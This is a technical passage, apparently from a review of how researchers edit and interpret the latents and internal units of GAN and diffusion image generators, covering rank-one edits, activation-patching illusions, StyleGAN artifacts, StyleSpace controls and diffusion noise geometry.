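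One edit to a StyleGAN2 church generator replaced domes with pointed spires. It changed 92% of the dome pixels, while fine-tuning all the generator's weights on the same task changed 41% and altered the rest of the image much more. Turning domes into trees worked for 49% of the pixels. An edit meant to add smiles raised the share of smiling faces only from 78% to 84%. Other edits produced images outside the original generator's range, such as horses wearing hats.

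They also compared a rank-one edit with ablation. The church generator sometimes drew text like the watermarks on stock photographs. For the ablation, they ranked the units by their activity on this text and set the top 30 or 60 to zero. The table shows how many visible watermarks remained in 1,000 images.

| Change to the generator | Middle of the image | Bottom of the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
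| 30 units at zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units at zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Ablating 60 units also distorted other parts of the images, whereas the rank-one edit changed little else. This suggests that a direction across many channels describes the text better than any list of units. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a search for the units with the largest causal effect might have found a better set to ablate. The rank-one edit also benefited from ablation, since it targeted a watermark that zeroing 30 units had already removed.

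In a PGGAN kitchen generator, switching on window units also adds reflections to distant shiny tables. To change this relationship, Bau and colleagues made 15 pairs of kitchens with and without bright windows, marked the reflections, and optimised a rank-one change to one layer to swap bright reflections with dim ones. In the edited generator, adding windows made the tables darker.

Some properties are less compact. A rank-three edit for removing glasses from faces left the side pieces of some glasses behind, and the skin where the lenses had been still looked distorted, as if by refraction.

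*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) adapted the method from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* to image classifiers. If a classifier fails to recognise cars with wooden wheels, for instance, the edit links the features of those wheels to the activations that normally indicate a car. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still builds on the method.

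### Interventions that work through an unused pathway

The kitchen edit shows that changing one layer can reverse the link between windows and reflections. It's tempting to conclude that this layer is where the generator stored the link. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a reason for caution. They studied language models, where researchers often replace the part of a layer's activations that lies along one direction with the corresponding part from another input. If v is a direction of length 1, this changes the activations r_B to

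$$r_B + \big(v^\top r_A - v^\top r_B\big)\,v$$

where r_A are the activations from the other input. If the output changes as expected, researchers may conclude that v represents the property in question. Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which this conclusion is wrong. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units and outputs x again:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first also equals x but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, though the output would change if it weren't. If x = 1 and we replace the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value for x = 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if we had replaced the signal, even though the third unit hasn't changed. This happens because the difference in the first unit between the two inputs moves the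 second unit from 0 to 2, a value it never normally takes.

The same thing can happen in a real model. Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small, an early language model, sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They tried to make the model answer "John" by patching in activations from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, along directions they had found by gradient descent. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

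| Replaced activations | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of fully connected layer 8 | -8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the next weight matrix multiplies to zero. Replacing one direction in layer 8 had a large effect, although replacing the whole layer had almost none. Most of that effect vanished without the disconnected part. For a direction in the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs, most of the effect remained without it. Makelov and colleagues therefore concluded that only the residual-stream direction faithfully represents the order of the names.

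They also showed that replacing activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. A rank-one edit can therefore succeed by activating an unused pathway, even in a layer that didn't store the original rule. This could explain an earlier finding that facts in a language model can be edited through layers that don't seem to store them. The same possibility applies to the kitchen edit, because Bau and colleagues optimised the change separately at each layer and kept the one with the lowest loss. The link is easy to reverse at the layer they chose, but the model may not have stored it there.

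Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The toy network partly supports the objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer can make the misleading direction the faithful one, so the distinction depends on which coordinates one treats as real. But one still can't infer a representation from a successful patch. In layer 8, the whole-layer patch, a check anyone can run, had already given a reason to doubt that inference.

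Image generators may be less prone to this problem. The fully connected layers in GPT-2 Small reduce 3,072 activations to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions must be disconnected. The convolution in the rewriting example maps 512 numbers at one position to 2,304, so no direction at a single position has to be disconnected. Some directions may still have very little effect, and changes made at many positions have more ways to cancel out.

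The opposite error is also possible, because removing a unit can change nothing even though the unit is important in normal use. Makelov and colleagues point to research on language models in which normally inactive components take over after an ablation.

### Activations the network never produces

The second unit in the toy network caused a problem because the intervention gave it a value outside its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that interventions commonly produce abnormal states. Their simplest example is a layer with two units whose normal states fill a circle of radius r centred at (0, 0). One input may give the state (r, 0) and another (0, r). Combining the first unit's value from the first state with the second unit's value from the second gives (r, r), which is outside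 the circle because it is 1.41r from the centre.

Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging single units will eventually produce abnormal states unless the normal states fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, every value of one unit can occur with every value of the others, which Besserve and colleagues required of a modular group seven years earlier. Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention in language models, including Makelov and colleagues' search for directions, moved activations away from their normal distribution.

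Such a shift is harmless if the later layers ignore it, because the output stays the same. It can be harmful if it activates pathways that are normally idle or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't test. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. The conference-room experiment supports the claim that setting 20 units to zero removes most windows, whether or not the generator ever produces that combination of activations itself. The claim that the generator normally uses those units to draw windows needs more evidence, such as overlap between the units' activations and windows in unedited images.

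Similar doubts apply to how researchers match parts of a network to concepts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that a standard score for such matches assumes that different concepts use separate activations, which may not be true of real networks. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 argument that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful non-linear method can match almost any explanation to a network. If so, a good match from such a method is weak evidence for the explanation.

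Grant and colleagues train interventions with a penalty that keeps the altered activations closer to normal ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the shift away from normal activations without making the intervention less accurate. On small synthetic tasks, a modified version also helped interventions work on unfamiliar inputs. Grant and colleagues call the penalty a first step because it makes harmful shifts less likely but can't rule them out.

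## Latent edits and internal methods applied to the same problems

Latent edits usually change many units at once, and setting units to zero can produce activations that never occur in normal use. How much each weakness matters depends on the problem, and researchers have used both kinds of method on some problems.

### Repairing bad images

PGGAN sometimes generates visibly faulty faces. In InterFaceGAN, Shen and colleagues treated quality as one more attribute. They labelled 4,000 bad faces by hand, trained a linear SVM to separate them from good ones, and moved the latent vectors of bad faces towards the good side of the boundary. In their examples, the faults gradually disappear.

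The examples don't show how often this works or how much else about the face changes. A "quality" direction can pick up correlations like any other attribute direction. For example, if the faulty faces were mostly in profile, moving towards "quality" would also turn heads to the front.

Bau and colleagues looked for the source of artifacts inside PGGANs trained on scenes. For each of the 512 units in a layer, they viewed the ten images out of 1,000 in which the unit was most active, and flagged the units whose images had obvious artifacts. They found 20 such units in about ten minutes. They then compared the effect of setting these units to zero with that of zeroing 20 random units. The last column gives the share of judgements in which online workers found the changed image more realistic than the original.

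| Images | FID (lower is better) | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | |
| 20 artifact units at zero | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units at zero | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random units are a useful control because they show that the improvement doesn't come from simply removing 4% of the layer. But the FID figures come from 10,000 images selected for high activity in the artifact units, so they don't show how much ordinary images improve, and they only weakly support the claim by Bau and colleagues that the repaired network beats state-of-the-art GANs.

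They also tried to find the units automatically. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and computed their FID against real photographs. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among those flagged by hand, while a random choice of 20 would have matched fewer than one on average. The automatic method is informative, but it disagrees with human judgement on half of the 20 units it ranked worst.

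The two repairs used generators trained on different images, so their results don't show which works better. The quality direction steers individual images away from the fault but leaves the faulty units in place. Its apparent success suggests that the latent vector alone could help predict a bad face before the generator makes it. Zeroing the units repairs every image at once. The units' activation maps show where in the picture the fault occurs, but the experiment doesn't show which latent vectors activate them.

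One could connect the two findings by recording a generator's artifact units while moving along its quality direction. If their activity fell as the fault disappeared, the direction would probably work by switching them off. Neither method shows why training produced artifact units or whether they do anything useful.

### Droplets in StyleGAN

Most images from the original StyleGAN contain a blemish that looks like a drop of water. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found the droplet in the network's activations even when it was hard to see in the finished image. It starts at a resolution of about 64 by 64, affects every feature map, and grows stronger at higher resolutions. This was puzzling because the discriminator should have been able to detect such a regular mark.

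They traced the droplet to adaptive instance normalisation, which divides each channel by its own standard deviation. This removes information about how strong the channels are relative to one another. Karras and colleagues suggested that the generator had learned to get around the problem with a large, localised spike. Suppose a 64 by 64 channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one of its 4,096 values becomes 128, the variance rises from 1 to

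$$1+\frac{128^2}{4096}\approx 5$$

Normalisation now divides the channel by about 2.2, so everything outside the spike is less than half as strong. The generator can control the strength of the rest of the channel by changing the spike's height.

The rare images without a droplet support this explanation. They make up perhaps 0.1% of images and are severely corrupted. In one that Karras and colleagues traced, the droplet failed to develop at 128 by 128 resolution, the facial features became too strong, and several spurious droplets formed in later layers. So zeroing the activations that form the droplet, as Bau and colleagues did with their artifact units, would probably have made most images worse.

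Karras and colleagues redesigned the normalisation instead. If s_i is the style's scale for input channel i, and w_ijk is the weight from that channel to output channel j at filter position k, StyleGAN2 uses the weights

$$w'_{ijk}=s_i\,w_{ijk},\qquad w''_{ijk}=\frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}(w'_{ijk})^2+\epsilon}}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The denominator estimates the output's standard deviation from the weights, assuming independent inputs with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate doesn't use the actual activations, so a spike can't affect it. Generators trained with this design had no droplets. FID on faces changed only from 4.40 to 4.39, even though the droplets had blemished most images.

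*Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) describes the same droplets in another network. Its remedy keeps the normalisation but limits the style's scale and bias to between 0 and 1. If this works as intended, normalisation may produce droplets only when combined with large scales. Consistent with this, Karras and colleagues note that styles can amplify a channel tenfold or more.

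A search for a "no droplet" direction could easily have misled researchers. Labels based on finished images would mark droplets as absent when they were only hidden, and the few images that really lack a droplet are broken.

Small latent edits, however, did help Karras and colleagues detect malformed objects. They compared two generators of cats that both had an FID of 8.53. The one that produced cat-shaped objects more often had a perceptual path length of 387, compared with 924 for the other. Within a single generator, images from regions with a short path length also tended to look better. Measuring path length requires no labelled images. Karras and colleagues suggest that training squeezes bad images into small regions of latent space, where the output changes rapidly. FID may not capture the difference because it uses an image classifier that relies more on texture than on shape.

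"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" added a training penalty that encourages equal steps in the latent space W to produce changes of equal size in the image. On faces, the penalty reduced the path length from 158.0 to 122.5 with little effect on FID. On cars, the path length fell from 981.6 to 651.2, but FID worsened from 2.83 to 3.43.

### Texture that sticks to pixel positions

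Videos of moving faces revealed another defect, in which the teeth stayed aligned with the camera when the head turned. Karras and colleagues blamed progressive growing, which starts training at low resolution and adds layers for higher ones, and they dropped it in StyleGAN2. But in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) used two latent edits to show that fine detail in StyleGAN2 still stuck to fixed pixel positions.

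One test averaged images from a small neighbourhood around a single latent vector. If fur moves with the animal, the average should be blurry, but StyleGAN2's averages kept sharp fur. Another test took the same short column of pixels from every image along an interpolation and placed the columns side by side. Moving hairs should trace a changing pattern, but StyleGAN2 produced horizontal streaks.

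These edits show that the texture sticks, but not how the generator gets information about pixel positions. Karras and colleagues identified several sources of this information, including image borders and the noise inputs. The hardest to remove was aliasing, in which a grid of samples misrepresents detail too fine for it. Upsampling leaves faint traces of the old pixel grid. For example, if a layer enlarges a 4 by 4 grid to 8 by 8 by repeating values, later layers can distinguish odd from even positions. Similar traces at every resolution together give the exact position. Non-linear steps such as ReLU also create detail too fine for the grid.

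The test of this explanation was to remove the sources and measure how well the image moves. StyleGAN3, the resulting design, starts from a pattern of waves that one can shift by any amount, instead of StyleGAN2's fixed 4 by 4 grid. If r₀ is this starting pattern, g the synthesis network and t a shift, the translation score in decibels is

$$\text{EQ-T}=10\log_{10}\frac{2^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\big(g(t(r_0);w)-t(g(r_0;w))\big)^2\big]}$$

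The score is higher when shifting the starting pattern and shifting the finished image give more similar results. The 2 is the range of pixel values, from -1 to 1. The table shows the effect of adding the main changes one after another, for faces at 256 by 256 pixels.

| Generator after each change | FID | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with the wave pattern | 4.79 | 16.23 |
| Noise inputs removed | 4.54 | 15.81 |
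| Simplified design | 5.21 | 19.47 |
| Margins around the image, better upsampling | 6.02 | 24.62 |
| Filtering around non-linear steps | 6.35 | 30.60 |
| Stronger filtering below the highest resolutions | 4.78 | 43.90 |
| Starting pattern that w can shift and rotate | 4.64 | 45.20 |
| Filters adapted to each layer | 4.62 | 63.01 |

A score of 16.23 corresponds to a typical error of about 15% of the pixel range, and 63.01 to about 0.07%. FID was a poor guide to this improvement because it got worse for three steps in a row while the translation score improved.

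Removing the noise inputs from the early version didn't help, probably because it had other sources of position information. But restoring the noise inputs to the finished generator reduced its score from 63.01 to 24.46. Removing a component can therefore have no effect even when that component can cause the defect by itself.

Karras and colleagues also point out that the path length penalty should encourage sticking, because texture that stays still counts as less change. When they restored the penalty, the translation score unexpectedly rose to 68.36, but FID worsened to 5.00. They suspect the images had become slightly blurrier. Path length, which helps detect malformed cats, could therefore in principle also favour images in which the fur texture sticks in place.

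On aligned faces at full resolution, the translation score rose from 13.58 for StyleGAN2 to 61.21 for the basic StyleGAN3. FID was slightly worse on these faces, at 2.79 instead of 2.70, although *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, presents the comparison as an improvement in FID too. StyleGAN2's feature maps all seem to encode the strength of a signal, while some of StyleGAN3's seem to encode positions on an object's surface. That interpretation comes from looking at typical maps, which is weaker evidence than changing them would be.

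The teeth still didn't move correctly. Karras and colleagues suspected that the discriminator preferred front teeth in certain places, a cause that inspecting the generator alone might not reveal. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) also reports bands on the skin in nearly every StyleGAN3 sample examined, and almost hexagonal patterns on glasses in one. The researchers didn't find the skin pattern in StyleGAN2 and thought the artifacts resembled StyleGAN3's feature maps. They judged this by eye, but the redesign may have replaced one defect with another.

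### Controlling one property at a time

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) compared several spaces for editing the same StyleGAN2 face generator: Z, W, W+ and the space of style values, which they called StyleSpace, or S. StyleGAN2 has one style value per channel, the scale s_i in the equation above. The face generator has 9,088 of them, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the layers that convert feature maps to colours.

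Editing S is close to intervening on units. Setting one scale to zero removes that channel from the next convolution, much as ablation does, although StyleGAN2 then rescales the remaining weights. Editing w normally changes many scales at once.

To compare the spaces, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and scored them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were common enough and, for each, used the faces with the highest and lowest 2% of scores. They then trained models to predict the attributes from the latent vectors and calculated three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high if each entry captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one entry. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

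| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

In a separate test on different images, disentanglement was 0.54 for W+ and 0.63 for S. As with InterFaceGAN, accuracy on extreme faces makes the attributes look more clearly separated than they are. The first two scores also depend on the choice of axes, so a low score in W doesn't rule out clean directions that combine several entries. In S, each entry belongs to a particular channel, so asking what a single entry does makes more sense.

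These scores show which entries predict an attribute, not what happens when one changes them. To find controls for particular parts of the image, Wu and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel responds to a small change in each style value. They then compared this map with a segmentation of the face:

$$OC_{u,c}=\frac{|(G_u>t_{u,c})\cap M_c|}{|M_c|^2}$$

G_u is the response map for channel u, and M_c is the region that a segmentation network assigns to category c, such as hair. The threshold t_{u,c} is set so that the part of G_u above it is the same size as M_c, and squaring the denominator gives more weight to small regions. A channel counts as local if its best overlap is with the same category in most of 1,000 images, and with any other category in at most half as many.

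This method found 1,871 local channels for faces, 31% of those that act on feature maps. It found 913 for cars (15%) and 421 for bedrooms (8%). Some of the face channels are very specific, with separate ones for the visibility of an ear, its shape and an earring. Wu and colleagues judged between four and ten of the ten most local channels in each region of the face to be meaningful.

A second search starts from examples of an attribute. For each style channel, it measures how far the examples' values differ from the channel's usual average, then divides the average difference by its variation across the examples. A high ratio means the channel is consistently unusual in those examples. With 1,000 examples per attribute and a manual check of the top 30 channels, this search found single-channel controls for 16 of 26 attributes. In tests on smiles, grey hair and sideburns, 20 examples were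 usually enough to put a known control among the top five when the search was limited to local channels in the relevant region. By comparison, InterFaceGAN used 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples per direction.

The controls don't correspond neatly to the labels. The same channel ranked first for both black and blond hair, and three channels appear in the lists for both fringes and receding hairlines. The search by examples also missed a channel for arched eyebrows that the search by region found.

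No single channel controlled whether a face looked young, although separate channels controlled wrinkles, grey hair and glasses. A single latent direction can change such a broad property. But the separate channels help to explain why glasses appeared when Shen and colleagues aged a StyleGAN face. They suggest that ageing and glasses have at least partly different controls, and that the same change in w affects both. This evidence is indirect, because Shen and colleagues used the original StyleGAN.

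Wu and colleagues also measured side effects. They edited 3,000 faces until a classifier's score for the target attribute had changed by a fixed amount, then averaged the changes in other attributes' scores. Editing single channels caused smaller side effects than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN for gender, grey hair and lipstick. The test covers only these three attributes, and the classifiers have biases. The lipstick classifier, for instance, could fail to recognise lipstick on a man.

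When Wu and colleagues inverted real photographs, S gave the most accurate reconstructions but the least natural edits, while W gave the reverse. This is probably because a search in S, like one in W+, has the extra freedom to choose combinations of styles that no single w produces. Starting from an encoder's estimate and refining it for only 50 steps gave both good reconstructions and good edits.

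The table compares the evidence and what it cost to obtain.

| Question | Evidence from latent edits | Evidence from internals | Labels and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can one repair bad images? | A "quality" direction repairs example faces | Zeroing 20 units reduces FID from 43.16 to 27.14 on affected images | Direction: 4,000 labelled faces and control of the input. Units: ten minutes of inspection and access to activations |
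| Why does StyleGAN draw droplets? | Little to offer, since most images have one | Feature maps and a redesign point to the normalisation | No labels, but access to activations and retraining |
| Why does texture stick? | Interpolation and averaging reveal the symptom | Step-by-step redesign points to aliasing and other sources of position information | No labels. Control of the input reveals the symptom, but explaining it takes retraining |
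| Can one property change alone? | Directions in W capture broad properties such as age, often with side effects | Single channels control 16 of 26 attributes, with fewer side effects in three tests | InterFaceGAN: 20,000 faces labelled by a classifier. StyleSpace: 10 to 30 examples in favourable cases, access to styles, and a segmentation network for local controls |

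## Input noise and internal features in diffusion models

The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion makes a 512 by 512 image by denoising a compressed code, a 64 by 64 grid with four channels. It starts with a random number for each of the code's 16,384 entries. Each number corresponds to a position in the image, unlike the entries of a GAN's latent vector. Adding an attribute direction to these numbers would add the same pattern at the same places in every image, so a pattern that changes the mouth in one portrait may change the cheek in another.

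A diffusion model also runs its network many times. In the deterministic sampling method of Song and colleagues, one step turns the noisy image x_t into the slightly cleaner x_{t−1}:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t,\qquad P_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad D_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_t$$

Here ε_t is the network's prediction of the noise in x_t, and ᾱ_t rises from almost 0 for pure noise to almost 1 for a finished image. P_t is the current estimate of the finished image, and D_t adds back a smaller amount of noise. A GAN computes each layer's activations once per image, whereas a diffusion model computes them again at every step. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) concludes that a diffusion model has a separate latent space for each step, and questions how far these spaces are organised by meaning.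 It describes a comparison in which colours that look similar to people had similar representations in StyleGAN but not in diffusion models.

The prompt also enters the network at every step. Many models strengthen its influence through guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. An edit to the noise therefore shows only what the noise determines for a given prompt and guidance strength.

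### Inverted photographs and combined noise vectors

Deterministic sampling makes inversion simple, because one can run the steps backwards from a photograph to a noise vector. But a good reconstruction is even weaker evidence about the model than it is with StyleGAN. Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024) point out in *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* that for any given image, even an untrained diffusion model has a noise vector that produces it.

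In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) checked whether the recovered vectors still resemble random noise. They inverted 200 photographs with a Stable Diffusion model, using different numbers of steps, and applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of a vector's entries below some value and the share expected for a Gaussian. With few inversion steps, most vectors had p-values of 10⁻⁵⁰ or lower. With more steps, the reconstructions improved and the p-values rose to levels that real noise can reach by chance. Yet many vectors that reproduced their photograph well still had extremely low p-values, and interpolating between such vectors often gave poor images. Rejecting vectors with p-values below 0.001 avoided many of these failures. Wulff and Torralba had similarly found that image error didn't reveal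 badly placed latent vectors in StyleGAN.

Having the right length does not guarantee a realistic image either. Bodin and colleagues tested a vector with equal entries and the most likely length for random noise. It produced failed images in Stable Diffusion and in Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a related method called flow matching. Ordinary noise rescaled to the same length produced realistic images. A vector of zeros also failed, even though it has the highest probability density of any vector. Its log-density in the Stable Diffusion model was -33,875, which implies that the vector had 36,864 entries. Ordinary noise with that many entries has an average log-density of about -52,300.

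The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does not account for the position of each entry in a noise vector. Sorting the entries from smallest to largest wouldn't change the p-value, but the model never trained on noise with such a pattern. Bodin and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests may not match what a particular network needs, and that many may be too strict.

They also proposed a way to combine any number of noise vectors. If the vectors x_k are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean μ, and w_k are the chosen weights, the combined vector is

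$$z=\Big(1-\frac{a}{\sqrt b}\Big)\mu+\frac{1}{\sqrt b}\sum_k w_kx_k,\qquad a=\sum_k w_k,\quad b=\sum_k w_k^2$$

The result has the same distribution as each x_k. For two vectors and a mean of zero, this is the correction that Agustsson and colleagues derived for GANs in 2017. The general version can also be used to average many images or lay out a grid of them.

Such corrections matter more in diffusion models because their inputs are so large. A vector with 36,864 entries normally has length 192, but the midpoint of a straight path between two of them has length 136. That is about 80 standard deviations too short, compared with nine for a GAN with 512 latent entries. Bodin and colleagues tested this on 1,250 pairs of inverted photographs, each pair from one ImageNet class, and used a classifier to check whether the images in between still belonged to that class.

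| Path between two photographs | Correct class | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9% | 199 |
| Spherical interpolation | 64.6% | 42.6 |
| Path optimised for likely lengths | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| Method of Bodin and colleagues | 67.4% | 38.9 |

Linear interpolation, which did only moderate damage in many GANs, ruins almost every image here. The new method does slightly better than spherical interpolation, which may be partly because the two move along nearly the same arc at different speeds. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the new method is about 18 degrees from the nearer endpoint, while spherical interpolation is about 22.5 degrees from it. If the evaluation used evenly spaced weights, more of the new method's images were close to one of the original photographs.

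Bodin and colleagues used the same formula to build a five-dimensional subspace of Stable Diffusion 3's noise from five pictures of sports cars. Points on a grid in this subspace produced varied, plausible cars, while the prompt kept the subject fixed. Without the correction, the grids produced either implausible images or the same image everywhere, depending on the model. The axes come from a matrix factorisation, so there is no reason to expect each to control a property with a name, such as colour or body shape.

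### Abrupt changes between neighbouring noise vectors

Valid noise doesn't guarantee a gradual transition. Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, mapped flat slices of the noise space of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each of three slices, they drew three random noise vectors and generated 60,000 images from

$$z=z_0+\alpha(z_1-z_0)+\beta(z_2-z_0)$$

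They chose α and β at random between 0 and 1 and rescaled z to a suitable length. Sampling was deterministic and took 50 steps, and the prompt was always "High quality picture, 4k, detailed".

To find where the images change quickly, they compared them using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They then fitted a function φ(t) to the slice, where t stands for the pair (α, β), so that the difference between the images at t and t′ corresponds to

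$$D(t,t')=\varphi(t)-\varphi(t')-\nabla\varphi(t')\cdot(t-t')$$

This is the height of the surface φ at t above its tangent plane at t′. Where φ curves sharply, a small change in α or β changes the image a lot. Lobashev and colleagues first checked the approach on two physics models with known solutions. In the Ising model of magnetism, their error in one key derivative was 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the better of two existing methods.

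In the diffusion model, the slices divided into regions, which Lobashev and colleagues call phases. The image changed fairly evenly within each region and abruptly at its boundaries. At one boundary, moving about 10⁻⁵ on the slice switched the picture between a mountain and a lion. Enlarging the boundary showed similar patterns down to differences of about 10⁻⁸, so the researchers describe it as fractal.

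The finest of these patterns may partly come from rounding. Lobashev and colleagues say the precision of 16-bit numbers limits how far they can enlarge the patterns, but between 0.5 and 1 these numbers are about 0.0005 apart. If the model stored its noise in this format, a shift of 0.00001 would leave most entries unchanged and move a few by a full rounding step. The output would still be extremely sensitive to tiny changes, but the pattern would depend on the rounding as well as the model.

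The choice of measuring network also matters. When Lobashev and colleagues trained a network to predict α and β from the pixels, it distinguished every image and the fitted surface was smooth. This doesn't contradict the CLIP result, because telling two images apart doesn't measure how different they are. But it is hard to reconcile with their statement that the boundaries stayed the same for every feature extractor they tested, unless they didn't count this network as one.

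They explain the jumps by the fact that images form separate groups. Suppose each "image" is a single number, half of them cluster around -1 and half around 1, and σ is the standard deviation within each cluster. Deterministic sampling keeps numbers in order, so noise just below 0 must move towards -1 and noise just above 0 towards 1. Comparing the densities of noise and images at 0 gives the factor by which sampling stretches a very small step there:

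$$\sigma\,e^{1/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The factor is 3.7 when σ = 0.5 and about 54,000 when σ = 0.2. Lobashev and colleagues derive a related quantity, the rate at which nearby points separate, which also grows without limit as σ shrinks.

An abrupt change along a path through the noise is therefore poor evidence that a diffusion model has memorised the images on either side. The change may be abrupt because there are few realistic images between a mountain and a lion. The prompt named no subject, so the noise determined which of the two the picture showed. A prompt asking for a lion would probably remove that boundary, though others might remain.

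Following the shortest path according to the fitted surface made little difference to the perceptual length, which was 3.12, compared with 3.17 for linear interpolation. Both figures varied between paths by more than this difference.

### Mild smiles from a model trained on extremes

Deschenaux and colleagues asked whether a diffusion model can produce intermediate values of an attribute that its training images lack. They used classifiers to select about 60,000 small celebrity portraits of people who were either clearly smiling or clearly not smiling. To estimate how many mild smiles remained in this set, they assumed that each of five classifiers was independently wrong 15% of the time. All five would then be wrong about once in 13,000 cases, or about five times in the whole set. Several classifiers could easily misclassify the same borderline face, so the true number may be higher.

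Ordinary samples from the trained model also had almost no mild smiles. Deschenaux and colleagues then guided the sampling with a classifier trained on the same extreme faces. Classifier guidance normally pushes the image towards one class, but they pushed it towards both classes with equal strength λ. If p is the classifier's probability that the face is smiling, this amounts to increasing

$$\lambda\log p+\lambda\log(1-p)$$

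which is largest at p = 1/2, so the guidance favours faces that the classifier can't decide about. A separate classifier scored 10,000 samples, and the researchers measured how far the scores were from an even spread, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. It fell from 3.5 with ordinary sampling to 0.61 with guidance towards both classes. The same approach produced intermediate ages and hair colours, and it also worked when they replaced the U-Net, the usual denoising network, with a transformer.

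A face that is hard to classify may not have a mild smile, so an experiment with simpler images is useful. Deschenaux and colleagues trained a model on pictures of a white circle, always in the left fifth or the right fifth of the frame. With guidance towards both sides, 78% of the generated circles were in the empty middle region, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points over ten runs. An edge detector measured the positions, so this result doesn't depend on a classifier to identify intermediate images. About 4% of the pictures had no circle or two circles.

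In an experiment closer to GAN interpolation, they added noise to two photographs, interpolated between the noisy versions and denoised the results deterministically. Faces interpolated between a smiling and an unsmiling person had mild smiles, without help from a classifier. However, they stopped adding noise halfway through the process. With the schedule they describe, each original photograph still has a weight of about 0.7 at that point, so the path partly blends the two pictures.

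These experiments show that someone who looks only at ordinary samples can badly underestimate what a diffusion model can produce. They don't show that the model can fill every gap, and Deschenaux and colleagues report that their models struggled with intermediate rotations of three-dimensional objects.

### Editing the U-Net bottleneck

In 2022, researchers began to edit activations inside diffusion models in much the same way as latent vectors in GANs. Most diffusion models then used a U-Net, which shrinks its activation grids to a small size and enlarges them again. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited the activations at the smallest size, which they named h-space. They left the trained weights alone and added a change Δh to the activations h_t. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion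 Models* (2023) describes the procedure, which amounts to

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t(\tilde x_t\mid h_t+\Delta h)+D_t(\tilde x_t\mid h_t)$$

The edit changes the estimate of the finished image, P_t, but not the noise that the step adds back, D_t. If it changed both, the two effects would largely cancel out within a step. Suppose ᾱ rises from 0.50 to 0.51 and the edit changes the predicted noise by δ. Editing both terms would change the next image by -0.714δ through P_t and by +0.700δ through D_t, a total of -0.014δ. Editing P_t alone has about 50 times the effect of editing both.

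The procedure applies the edit only while the model is forming high-level content, then returns to ordinary sampling. Kwon and colleagues report that in h-space the same Δh has similar effects on different images, scaling it scales the effect, moderate changes don't ruin the image, and the edits behave consistently across steps. They tested the method on three model architectures and on photographs of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms, as well as faces from artworks. Bodin and colleagues say that Kwon and colleagues used CLIP to find their directions, including one that adds glasses.

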